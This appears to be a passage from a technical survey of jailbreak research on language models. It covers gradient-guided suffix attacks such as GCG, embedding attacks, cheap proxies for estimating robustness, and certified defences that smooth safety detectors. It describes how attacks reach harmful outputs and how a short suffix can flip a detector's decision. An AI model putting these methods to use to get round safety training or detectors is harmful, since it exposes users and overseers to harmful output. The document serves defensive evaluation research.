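In one ablation, adding gradients reduced the average success rate by about half, even though most attacks use gradients to choose which tokens to test. Chen and colleagues argue that gradients are unreliable when a defense includes steps that can't be differentiated. They also note that computing gradients takes an extra forward and backward pass at every step of the attack.

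A test by Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, suggests that gradients are a weak guide to choosing replacement tokens even without such a defense. For each of 20 harmful requests, they chose four random positions in the suffix and tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, which gave them the true ranking of all possible replacements. They compared this with the ranking GCG would get from the gradient, using a score that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for a random one. On four chat models, the gradient ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517.

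For image classifiers, the same score is usually above 0.90. An image attack changes each pixel only slightly, and a gradient predicts the effect of small changes well. Replacing a token moves its embedding a long way, and the loss may not keep changing at the same rate over that distance. This method never rounds, but it has the same problem that makes rounding unreliable.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gradients help only marginally. Their own attack results support this for Llama-3 but not for Llama-2. They compared GCG with a version that picks its candidates at random:

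| Method and steps | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps | 53.5% | 44.5% |
| Random candidates, 500 steps | 28.0% | 33.5% |
| Random candidates, 1,000 steps | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG, 1,000 steps | 63.5% | 59.0% |

A GCG step takes 85 percent longer than a step with random candidates, so 500 GCG steps take about as long as 925 random-candidate steps. Given roughly equal time, random candidates did slightly better than GCG on Llama-3 and much worse on Llama-2. GCG tests its candidates before adopting one, so even a slight tendency to include good tokens among them can add up over hundreds of steps.

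The method's main contribution is a better starting point for the attack. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model until the copy complies with harmful requests, saving versions along the way. It then attacks the most compliant version, uses the resulting suffix to start the attack on a less compliant one, and continues until it reaches the original model. With random candidates and 1,000 steps, this succeeded on 76.5 percent of requests to Llama-3 and 99.5 percent to Llama-2.

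GCG failed on 73 of 200 requests to Llama-2, and the new attack failed on one of the same 200, so working prompts existed for at least 72 of GCG's failures. Like a known solution, this shows that GCG missed prompts that work, but the evidence comes from actual jailbreaks and is available only after someone finds a better search. GCG's results alone could not distinguish these 72 requests from one with no working prompt.

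### How to measure the gap

An experiment on the integrality gap needs to know the best value on both sides. The relaxed side is often the easier one, because the relaxed optimum lies between 0 and the loss $\hat r$ that gradient descent finds. This gives

$$v_D - \hat r \;\le\; v_D - v_R \;\le\; v_D.$$

Anyone who knows $v_D$ therefore knows the gap to within $\hat r$, but the only general way to find $v_D$ is to try every discrete prompt.

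Testing every possible suffix is feasible for very short suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a rate of 1,000 prompts per second, testing all 32,000 one-token suffixes would take half a minute. Testing the roughly one billion two-token suffixes would take 12 days, and the roughly 33 trillion three-token suffixes about 1,000 years. Restricting the vocabulary makes slightly longer suffixes manageable. With 100 allowed tokens, there are 100 million four-token suffixes, which would take a little over a day to test. For a fair comparison, the relaxed attack would then have to mix only the same 100 tokens.

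Running the relaxed attack once with mixtures and once with free vectors would show how much of the gap for free vectors comes from leaving the region between the token embeddings, since both gaps use the same $v_D$. This would help judge attacks such as the one on reasoning models, where the attack's vector probably lay far outside that region.

Wang and colleagues came closest to such an experiment. They tried every token at 80 positions per model, which took about 2.6 million runs for a vocabulary of 32,000. The lowest loss at each position is the exact $v_D$ for a problem in which the attacker can change only that token. But they used these losses to judge the gradient's ranking of tokens, and didn't optimize a mixture or a free vector at the same positions. This step would have bounded 80 gaps per model. The bounds would be tight wherever the relaxed loss came close to zero, which is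 more likely for free vectors than for mixtures.

We still couldn't infer the gap for 20 tokens from the gap for one, because allowing more tokens to change can lower both optima, and the discrete one may fall faster. The random-target benchmark is an extreme example. A single token can't specify ten random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000, the counting argument implies that the best one-token prompt has an average loss of at least 9.3 per target token. A single free vector can probably bring the loss close to zero, since one vector can make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce more than 1,000 tokens, so the gap for one position is probably above 9. With 15 positions, the shortcut gives an upper bound on the gap of about 0.04 on Qwen.

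Jailbreak targets are less random than this, so the gap may close with fewer tokens, or refusal training may keep it open until there are more. Exact measurements at one, two, three and four tokens would show whether the gap shrinks as tokens are added, but they couldn't prove how large it is at 20.

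## Relaxed attacks as predictors of robustness

A developer may only need to know which of several models is hardest to jailbreak, not the size of the integrality gap. If embedding attacks and text attacks succeed on the same models, a few seconds of gradient descent could replace half an hour of discrete search.

### Bounds and correlations

The inequality $v_R \le v_D$ holds for each model and each request. A correlation between two success rates means only that they tend to rise together across a group of models, so any one model can be an exception.

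An attack's success rate can be an upper bound on the success of text attacks without predicting which models are easier to attack, and vice versa. If free vectors succeed on every request for every model, their success rate is a valid bound but can't be used to compare models. The success rate of plain harmful requests, with nothing added, may be higher for models that are easier to attack. But a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because a plain request is itself a discrete prompt, and the best text attack succeeds at least as often.

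In practice, embedding attacks may miss the best vectors and do worse than text attacks. When Li and colleagues ran Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack on Llama-3.2, it succeeded on 18.1 percent of requests, while the text attack GCG succeeded on 23.5 percent. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference for Mistral-7B. Optimized vectors succeeded on 70 percent of requests and an improved version of GCG on 95 percent. Plain requests succeeded on 99 percent, so adding the optimized vectors lowered the success rate.

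### A test on 33 models

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested how well cheap attacks predict the success of expensive ones. They took 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 300 harmful requests. For each request, six text attacks produced 727 candidate prompts:

| Attack | How it produces prompts | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
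| GCG | Gradient-guided token swaps | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | A model trained to write suffixes | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Handwritten templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Repeated variation of handwritten jailbreaks | 100 |
| BEAST | Beam search over added tokens | 40 |
| PAIR | A second language model revises the prompt | 25 |

The ensemble succeeded on a request if any of the 727 prompts produced an answer that two judge models both classified as harmful. Testing the ensemble took more than seven million attempts in total.

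The researchers compared these results with three proxies: an embedding attack, prefilling (in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer), and the plain request. On an H100 GPU, the ensemble took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about 5 seconds, and prefilling and the plain request about 1 second each. Testing one model on all 300 requests therefore takes six days with the ensemble, 25 minutes with the embedding attack and 5 minutes with plain requests.

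Beyer and colleagues used three measures of agreement. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for the models' ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of models that both methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the rank correlations with the ensemble across model families:

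| Proxy | Spearman | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Embedding attack | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Prefilled answer | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The paper labels only the figures for plain requests. It does not say which attack each of the other two pairs of figures belongs to, so the table assigns them in the order the paper names the attacks. This assignment fits the paper's conclusion that prefilling is generally the worst of the three. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.83 means that plain requests put about 91 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with about 86 percent for the embedding attack.

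The abstract is easy to misread because it reports a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 for plain requests and embedding attacks together. The 0.94 is for plain requests. The 0.87 must be for the embedding attack, because plain requests fit a line poorly. They succeed less than 5 percent of the time on most models, and much more often only on models that the ensemble breaks almost every time. In the abstract of the workshop version, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97 instead.

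Comparisons among related models gave similar results. For variants of Llama-3-8B, plain requests had a linear correlation of only 0.62 but ranked the models at least as well as the other proxies. Beyer and colleagues also applied circuit breaker training to Llama-3-8B for between 1 and 300 steps. According to the main text, plain requests ranked the resulting models significantly better than the other proxies did, but a figure caption describes all three as similarly predictive. All three proxies also tracked the ensemble closely during training against continuous attacks, but this test had only four checkpoints, which a useless proxy would have a 1 in 24 chance of ordering correctly.

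The embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did when the researchers used fewer than 50 requests, and worse when they used more. If a model complies with 2 percent of plain requests, there is a 67 percent chance that it complies with none of them in a sample of 20, and so looks the same as a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance is 0.2 percent.

Plain requests involve no relaxation, yet they gave the best ranking. The embedding attack's predictive power therefore probably has little to do with the set of vectors containing every text prompt. A simpler explanation is that all these success rates depend on how thoroughly the developer trained the model to refuse.

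The correlations may also look stronger than they are. Of the 33 models, 24 are listed as existing models and the other nine are checkpoints that the researchers trained from Llama-3-8B, so the 33 are far from independent. The same two judges also scored both the proxies and the ensemble. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) found that judge models are unreliable under attack, partly because different models write in different styles. If a judge wrongly flags one model's answers as harmful more often than other models' answers, it raises that model's success rates for both the proxies and the ensemble, and so raises the correlation. If the judges wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, and their errors were independent, then over 727 attempts per request they would record a false success on 52 percent of requests.

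### Proxies that succeed too often or too rarely

A proxy can't distinguish more robust models from less robust ones if it succeeds on nearly all of them. The noise attack in Dubey and colleagues, an extreme case, adds random noise to the embeddings of a harmful request and tries again with new noise until the model complies. It eventually worked on every request for all six models they tested, although the success rate of the improved GCG ranged from 44 to 95 percent.

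The four chat models that Li and colleagues attacked show a milder version of the problem. Their embedding attack succeeded on 72 to 79 percent of requests, while GCG succeeded on 8 to 38 percent. Llama-2 was the most vulnerable of the four to GCG and the least vulnerable to the embedding attack. The uncertainty intervals for the embedding attack overlap, so its ranking of the models is partly due to chance. Schwinn and colleagues' weaker attack succeeded on 18 to 49 percent of requests and ranked the models in nearly the same order as GCG did. A stronger relaxed attack can therefore be a worse predictor of vulnerability to GCG, though four models are too few to show how often this happens.

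Even a perfect ranking can hide large differences. Easley and Farquhar tested five versions of Gemma 2 9B with their embedding attack and with PEZ, which ends in real tokens:

| Version | Embedding attack | PEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

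LIRA is the paper's own defense. The five versions rank in the same order under PEZ and the embedding attack. But circuit breakers lowered PEZ's success rate by 35 percentage points and the embedding attack's by only 1.6, which is about the sampling error with 300 requests.

Plain requests have the opposite problem, because well-trained models refuse nearly all of them. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 plain requests, always taking the most probable next token, and found no harmful answers. With 18 jailbreak templates, three of the four models gave a harmful answer to every request. The paper also estimated how much probability each model gave to harmful answers it hadn't chosen. For plain requests, this was higher for Mistral-7B (0.211) than for two Qwen models (0.004 each), but with the best template for each request, it was lower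 for Mistral (0.78) than for the Qwen models (0.91 each).

Plain requests succeeded against Mistral-7B 0 percent of the time in this study and 99 percent of the time in the one by Dubey and colleagues, who sampled 20 answers per request and counted the request as successful if any answer was harmful. If every answer had a 0.211 chance of being harmful, 99 percent of requests would produce at least one harmful answer in 20. The number of samples could therefore explain the whole difference, although the judges also differed.

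Even if every model can be jailbroken, models can still differ in how much effort it takes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke every frontier system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Researchers could similarly measure robustness to embedding attacks by the number of gradient steps or the share of embedding dimensions the attacker needs.

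### From a correlation to a safety claim

Suppose a developer has run both a proxy and a text ensemble on models A to D, and finds that the ensemble's success rate is always 15 percentage points higher than the proxy's. The proxy succeeds on only 5 percent of requests to a new model, E, so the developer predicts 20 percent for the ensemble. In this invented example, we also know the share of requests for which some text prompt works:

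| Model | Proxy | Predicted | Ensemble | Some prompt works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| B | 75% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| C | 65% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| D | 60% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| E | 5% | 20% | 50% | 70% |

The proxy, the ensemble and the true vulnerability rank the five models in the same order. The linear correlation between the proxy and the ensemble is 0.98, higher than any Beyer and colleagues reported. Even so, the developer would expect model E to resist every text prompt on 80 percent of requests, but it does so on only 30 percent.

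Thirty percentage points of this error come from the fitted line. This part of the error could arise if E's developer had trained it against the proxy, as when a model trained with continuous attacks is tested with an embedding attack, because such training can lower the proxy's success rate much more than that of text attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint with the best proxy score, which creates the same problem to a lesser degree. Running the ensemble on E would reveal this part of the error, but then the developer would no longer need the proxy.

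The other 20 points come from prompts that the ensemble missed. If the judges are right, the ensemble's success rate is a lower bound on what text attacks can achieve, and better discrete optimizers keep raising such bounds. Trying more settings of one attack can also raise the success rate substantially. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best version of an attack on Mistral-7B succeeded on 81 percent of requests, but at least one of the 36 versions succeeded on each of the 100 requests. A proxy that predicted the 81 percent exactly would still have missed 19 vulnerable requests.

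We also can't use an accurate average to identify which requests are safe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. Failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models whose pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. Models with the same training data and safety training can thus differ in which prompts break them.

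### Tests by other researchers

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest independent test. It compared text attacks with attacks on embeddings, activations and weights, using 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. It measured success by how much an attack raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The results of embedding attacks correlated with those of the best of five text attacks, but less strongly with those of a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper also tested nine models on harmful requests, eight trained to refuse and one to comply, and found no clear correlation between the results of attacks on the models' internals and those of the five text attacks.

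Text attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, and were the best predictors of average success under other text attacks. This agrees with the study by Beyer and colleagues, in which plain requests performed strongly. But adding attacks on the model's internals improved predictions of the worst case. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, but matched or beat the private attack on only 60. Che and colleagues call fine-tuning a conservative estimate, which is reasonable for these models, but the exceptions show that it doesn't bound the success of text attacks.

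Across the six models in the study by Dubey and colleagues, ranking by response to plain requests has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with ranking under the improved GCG, compared with 0.43 for ranking by response to optimized vectors. Without Mistral-7B, the correlations are 0.70 for plain requests and 1.00 for optimized vectors, so which proxy looks better depends on whether that one model is included.

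Evidence on larger models comes from text alone. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted the success rates of 2,622 fixed prompts on 79 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used each model's responses to a small sample of prompts and its similarity to models they had already tested. With 50 prompts, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. These predictions cover only a fixed list of prompts, while an attacker who adapts to the model can use others.

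Cisco found much worse agreement between attack success rates for single messages and for longer conversations on 15 proprietary models. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18 to 73 percent in longer conversations, while Amazon Nova Lite's fell by 35 points. Only the companies that hold these models' weights, or testers they give access to, could check whether embedding attacks predict either rate better.

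## Lower bounds that hold for real tokens

A relaxation guarantees robustness to real tokens only if someone proves that every relaxed prompt fails. Researchers have proved this for small text classifiers by bounding the network's calculations layer by layer, but the bounds become too loose for large language models. The main certificates for jailbreaks use a different relaxation, which leaves the prompt as text and replaces the safety detector with the worst detector that fits its measured behavior.

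### Boxes around word embeddings

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) certifies the robustness of classifiers that label movie reviews as positive or negative. The attacker can change every word at once, replacing each with one of up to eight similar words, so the median review has $10^{31}$ possible versions.

A classifier's margin $m$ is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attacker tries to push $m$ below zero, so if a proved lower bound on $m$ is above zero, no version of the review changes the label.

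To get such a bound, Jia and colleagues find the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate among the allowed words at each position. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed embeddings. Interval bound propagation then computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a weighted sum have midpoints $c_j$ and half-widths $r_j$, the sum $\sum_j a_j x_j$ has the midpoint $\sum_j a_j c_j$ and the half-width $\sum_j |a_j| r_j$. For a ReLU unit, it's enough to apply the function to both ends of the range. The last layer gives a range for the margin, and its lower end is the bound $b$:

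$$b \;\le\; \min_{\text{box}} m \;\le\; \min_{\text{hull}} m \;\le\; \min_{\text{texts}} m.$$

Each inequality can be strict. Suppose one position allows two words with the embeddings $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$. Both words give a margin of 0.5, and so does every mixture of them. But the box also contains $(1, 1)$, where the margin is $-0.5$, so the box can't certify the classifier even though the margin is positive for both words.

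Jia and colleagues reduced these losses by training the network to have good bounds. They also trained a layer that moves the word embeddings so that boxes fit them more tightly. The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
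| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two numbers in each row. For the third network, they are less than one percentage point apart. For the second, they are 0.3 and 35.2 percent, and we can't tell whether the attack is too weak or the bound is too loose. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent. Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

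### A limit on the number of changes

A box allows every word to change at once, which is wasteful if the attacker can change only a few. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a convex hull that takes the limit into account. Let $x_0$ be the embeddings of the original text, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the changes that each allowed single substitution makes to them. If the attacker can make up to $\delta$ substitutions, the corners of the hull are $x_0$ and all the points $x_0 + \delta v_k$. A text with $\delta$ substitutions lies inside, because it is the average of $\delta$ corners:

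$$x_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_\delta = \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{k=1}^{\delta} (x_0 + \delta v_k).$$

For a text of 50 words with eight alternatives each, the hull has 401 corners and covers about ten million texts with up to three substitutions. Huang and colleagues pass each corner through the first layer, which gives the exact range of every weighted sum over the hull, and use ordinary intervals for the later layers. But the corners exaggerate each substitution by a factor of $\delta$, so the network must also withstand changes that no word can produce.

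Their texts were short enough to check some of the results exhaustively. They trained one character-based classifier against the gradient-guided attack HotFlip and allowed up to three typos per sentence. It classified 74.9 percent of sentences correctly under HotFlip, but only 25.8 percent when they tried every allowed combination of typos, up to 1.4 million per sentence. A classifier trained with interval bounds scored 73.1 percent on both tests.

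For networks trained in other ways, the bounds were usually too loose to verify much. Huang and colleagues suspected that the embeddings of the allowed words were too far apart, so they switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together. This raised the share of sentences they could verify by up to 33.2 percentage points.

### Deep networks and arbitrary suffixes

Interval bounds loosen with depth because they ignore how the numbers in a layer depend on one another. Suppose a layer turns two numbers $x$ and $y$ into $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. Applying this layer twice gives back $x$ and $y$, so after 32 layers the output equals the input. If the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, so do the outputs. But the intervals widen by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each layer, so the final bounds are $-65{,}536$ and $65{,}536$.

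Real networks have the same problem. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) obtained much tighter bounds by tracking approximately how each number in the network depends on the input. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) verified synonym substitutions, but its Transformer had only one layer and a hidden size of 64. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) certifies a small ball around each word's embedding, which covers only the synonyms inside it.

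Attention makes long inputs difficult as well. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an attention score of 0, and 20 suffix tokens can each have any score from $-5$ to $5$. A single suffix token can then receive up to 65 percent of the attention. If we bound each token separately, the bounds for the 20 suffix tokens add up to 1,300 percent, although the true total can't exceed 100.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removes this particular error by finding the exact worst case for a weighted average of the attention weights, given a range for each score. It also proves that no method using only those ranges can do better. On small image classifiers, the method often certified far more inputs than a standard verifier. But in a test on synthetic attention problems, the share it certified fell from 18.0 percent with 4 tokens to 5.3 percent with 8, 0.7 percent with 16 and zero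 with 32 or more. The problems also became harder, since the average margin under the best attack fell from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.07 with 32. But the average proved bound with 32 tokens was much lower than that margin, at $-0.47$.

An unrestricted suffix makes all of this worse because the box at each suffix position has to contain the embeddings of all 32,000 tokens instead of nine similar words, so the intervals are wide before the first layer. Better arithmetic can't fully solve the problem, because even the convex hull contains every mixture of tokens, including any that succeed in a relaxed attack. A useful proof would have to exclude those mixtures while keeping all the real tokens.

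Models that read text with a fixed-size memory avoid some of these difficulties. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied state-space models, whose memory is a list of numbers updated after each token. For some of these models, the update multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a term computed from recent tokens. Carrying intervals from one token to the next then makes the bounds no looser, although computing the factors and added terms can still make them much looser. For updates that rotate the memory, intervals can grow without limit even when the memory shrinks. In one example, a disturbance of size $\epsilon$ at every token never moves the memory by more than $4.7\epsilon$, but the interval bound after 50 tokens is about $22{,}700\epsilon$.

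Xie and Alanwar also derived a certificate that covers every context, of any length, made from a given set of tokens. This is close to what a defender would want against arbitrary added text, but in their tests the certificate was informative mainly when the set contained a single token, so the attacker could choose only how often to repeat it.

### Relaxing the detector instead of the prompt

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, a model that reads a prompt and classifies it as harmful or harmless. They use only the detector's outputs, so they don't have to bound the network's internal calculations. Their method applies randomized smoothing to tokens. The defender makes many copies of the prompt with tokens changed at random, runs the detector on each copy and averages the results.

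Let $f(z)$ be the detector's output on a noisy copy $z$, from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the prompt $x$ turns into $z$. The smoothed detector computes

$$g(x) = \sum_z f(z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

and flags the prompt if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. An attacker changes $d$ tokens of a harmful prompt $x$ to get a prompt $x'$ with $g(x') < \tau$. The defender has measured $g(x) = p_A$ on the original prompt and wants to know how low $g(x')$ can be.

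The detector is too complicated to analyze, so Chen and colleagues replace it with an arbitrary function $f'$ that has the same average on the original prompt:

$$\min_{f'} \sum_z f'(z)\, p(z \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_z f'(z)\, p(z \mid x) = p_A, \quad 0 \le f'(z) \le 1.$$

The actual detector is one of the functions allowed here, so $g(x')$ can't be lower than this minimum. The minimization relaxes only the detector, which it treats as unknown. Both $x$ and $x'$ remain sequences of tokens, so the certificate needs no embeddings or rounding.

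This is a fractional knapsack problem. Each noisy text $z$ is an item with a clean mass $p(z \mid x)$ and an adversarial mass $p(z \mid x')$. We can take any fraction of each item, and we want to collect a clean mass of exactly $p_A$ with as little adversarial mass as possible. The best way is to take the items with the lowest ratio of adversarial to clean mass first. Suppose a solution instead uses part of an item with ratio $r'$ while some of an item with a lower ratio $r$ is left over. Moving a small clean mass $\varepsilon$ from the first item to the second keeps the total at $p_A$ and changes the adversarial mass by $\varepsilon(r - r')$, which is negative, so the solution was not optimal.

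Suppose there are only two noisy texts, with clean masses of 0.6 and 0.4 and adversarial masses of 0.2 and 0.8, and $p_A = 0.5$. The ratios of adversarial to clean mass are $1/3$ and 2, so we start with the first text. Five sixths of it gives a clean mass of 0.5, so we take none of the second. The adversarial mass is $0.2 \times 5/6$, or about 0.167.

The worst detector in this example gives the first text a score of 0.83. If we know that the detector outputs only 0 or 1, we have to take each text completely or not at all, which is a 0-1 knapsack problem. No selection has a clean mass of exactly 0.5, so we require at least 0.5. This also suits measurements, which give only a lower confidence limit on $p_A$. The second text alone has too little clean mass, and both together have an adversarial mass of 1, so choosing only the first text gives the lowest adversarial mass, 0.2. At a threshold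 of 0.18, the 0-1 bound certifies the detector, but the fractional bound doesn't.

The difference of 0.033 is an integrality gap. The fractional solution splits at most one text, and taking that text completely gives a valid 0-1 solution, so the gap can't exceed that text's adversarial mass. The integrality gap for prompts has no such limit when the loss is arbitrary. Dynamic programming solves the 0-1 problem exactly, but the number of noisy texts grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped texts with the same ratio and used the fractional bound for all their reported certificates.

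If $p_A$ is all we know about a detector with outputs between 0 and 1, no method can prove a higher bound than the fractional one, because some detector with that $p_A$ attains it. That detector may be very different from the real one, but proving a higher bound would require more information about the real detector.

### Random masking

The calculation becomes simple if the noise replaces each token with a mask independently with probability $\beta$. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ in $d$ positions. With probability $\beta^d$, the noise masks all of them, and the result is equally likely to come from either prompt, so the ratio is 1. Otherwise, the noisy copy of $x$ shows at least one token that $x'$ doesn't have in that position, so $x'$ can't produce this copy and the ratio is 0.

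The worst detector uses up the texts with ratio 0 first. They have a total clean mass of $1 - \beta^d$ and cost nothing, so only the rest of $p_A$ counts:

$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $p_A = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is $0.99 - (1 - 0.531) = 0.521$ when six tokens are changed and 0.468 when seven are. The certified radius, the largest number of changed tokens for which the guarantee holds, is therefore six.

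These values simplify the arithmetic but are hard to achieve. At $\beta = 0.9$, a 20-token request is fully masked in 12 percent of copies. To reach $p_A = 0.99$, the detector would have to flag most of these copies, and it would then also flag most fully masked copies of harmless requests of that length. It could reach 0.99 without flagging fully masked copies only if the request had at least 44 tokens.

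The same reasoning limits the radius for any $\beta$. Suppose the harmful meaning depends on $K$ tokens, and the detector never flags a copy in which the noise has masked all of them. Then $p_A$ is at most $1 - \beta^K$. A certificate for $d$ changes requires $p_A \ge 1 - \beta^d + \tau$, so $d$ must be less than $K$. For example, if a request is harmful because of one verb and one noun, masking can certify at most one changed token.

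*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a defense that keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens. If an attacker changes three tokens in a 40-token prompt, a random sample of 4 tokens misses all three changes 72 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 does so 12 percent of the time. The smaller sample gives a better guarantee for the same detection rate, but it leaves the detector less text to classify.

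### The radii for actual detectors

Chen and colleagues turned chat models into detectors by asking them to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and tested them on 50 harmful requests. They tried both masking tokens and replacing them with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same $p_A$, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking at the noise levels they used, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the two radii are nearly always equal. In the main tests, a diffusion language model repaired each noisy copy before the detector classified it.

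When each token was replaced with probability 0.1, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02, so on average the guarantee covers about two changed tokens anywhere in the request. The three smaller models averaged between 1.02 and 1.86. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies of each request and a 99 percent confidence limit on $p_A$.

The radii depend on a threshold of only $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, meaning that the smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. A higher threshold would make the certificates nearly worthless, as these averages over three of the detectors show:

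| Threshold | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The drop follows from the masking formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the original has a guaranteed average of only $\beta^2 = 0.01$ after two changes. Such a low threshold is practical only if the detector almost never flags a noisy copy of a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt in a set. When the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the 99 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate for that prompt is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. They note that they set the threshold on the same prompts, so the result doesn't establish the false alarm rate for new ones. Applying the threshold also takes many detector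 runs, because with only 1,000 copies, a prompt exactly at the threshold would produce no flagged copy about 95 percent of the time.

The larger figure of 6.41 comes from a different setting. For the Llama-3-8B detector, Chen and colleagues added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request and replaced each token after the first ten with a probability of 0.25. The radius counts substitutions among those tokens. It doesn't cover a suffix of arbitrary length, because the noise never inserts or deletes tokens.

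The untouched beginning often preserves the harmful meaning, so $p_A$ stays high despite the stronger noise. Masking did slightly better, with an average of 6.57. This is close to the maximum of 7 at $\beta = 0.25$, since a certificate requires $\beta^d \ge \tau$ however good the detector is. Certifying 20 substitutions would require masking at least 61 percent of the tokens. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the detector receives only the first ten tokens and the radius becomes infinite, but the detector also cannot account for added text that makes the request harmless.

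A large radius can thus reflect a detector that no longer responds to the meaning of a prompt. Chen and colleagues judged how many tokens carry the harmful meaning of each request, and estimated that this meaning survives an average of 2.12 arbitrary token changes. When GPT-4o repaired the masked copies for the Llama-3-8B detector, the average certified radius was 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently guess the missing harmful words from context, so the detector kept flagging prompts after those words were gone.

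### Certificates beside attack results

These randomized defenses look much more robust when tested with attacks. Chen and colleagues ran their strongest attack, with 20 suffix tokens, on three chat models. Without a defense, or with any of four defenses that use no randomness, the models refused at most 2 percent of the requests. With masking or random replacement, they refused 80 to 88 percent. These percentages are upper bounds on worst-case robustness, and Chen and colleagues consider them very loose because the noise makes it hard to tell during the search whether a token swap has helped.

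They give an example of a suffix that the search could have found. It asks the model not to answer the question, and the masking-based detector then classifies the harmful request as safe. The suffix isn't a jailbreak, since a model that follows it won't answer. But it shows that a few ordinary words can reverse the detector's decision, and a 20-token suffix has room for these words and more.

The 80 to 88 percent and the radii of 2.02 and 6.41 can't be combined into a single range for worst-case robustness. The percentages are based on whether a chat model's answer contains a refusal phrase after a 20-token attack. The radii describe whether a smoothed detector still flags a request after a few substitutions. A certificate guarantees only the detector's decision near one particular prompt, so a developer who wants to prevent harmful answers also has to block every prompt that the detector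 flags.

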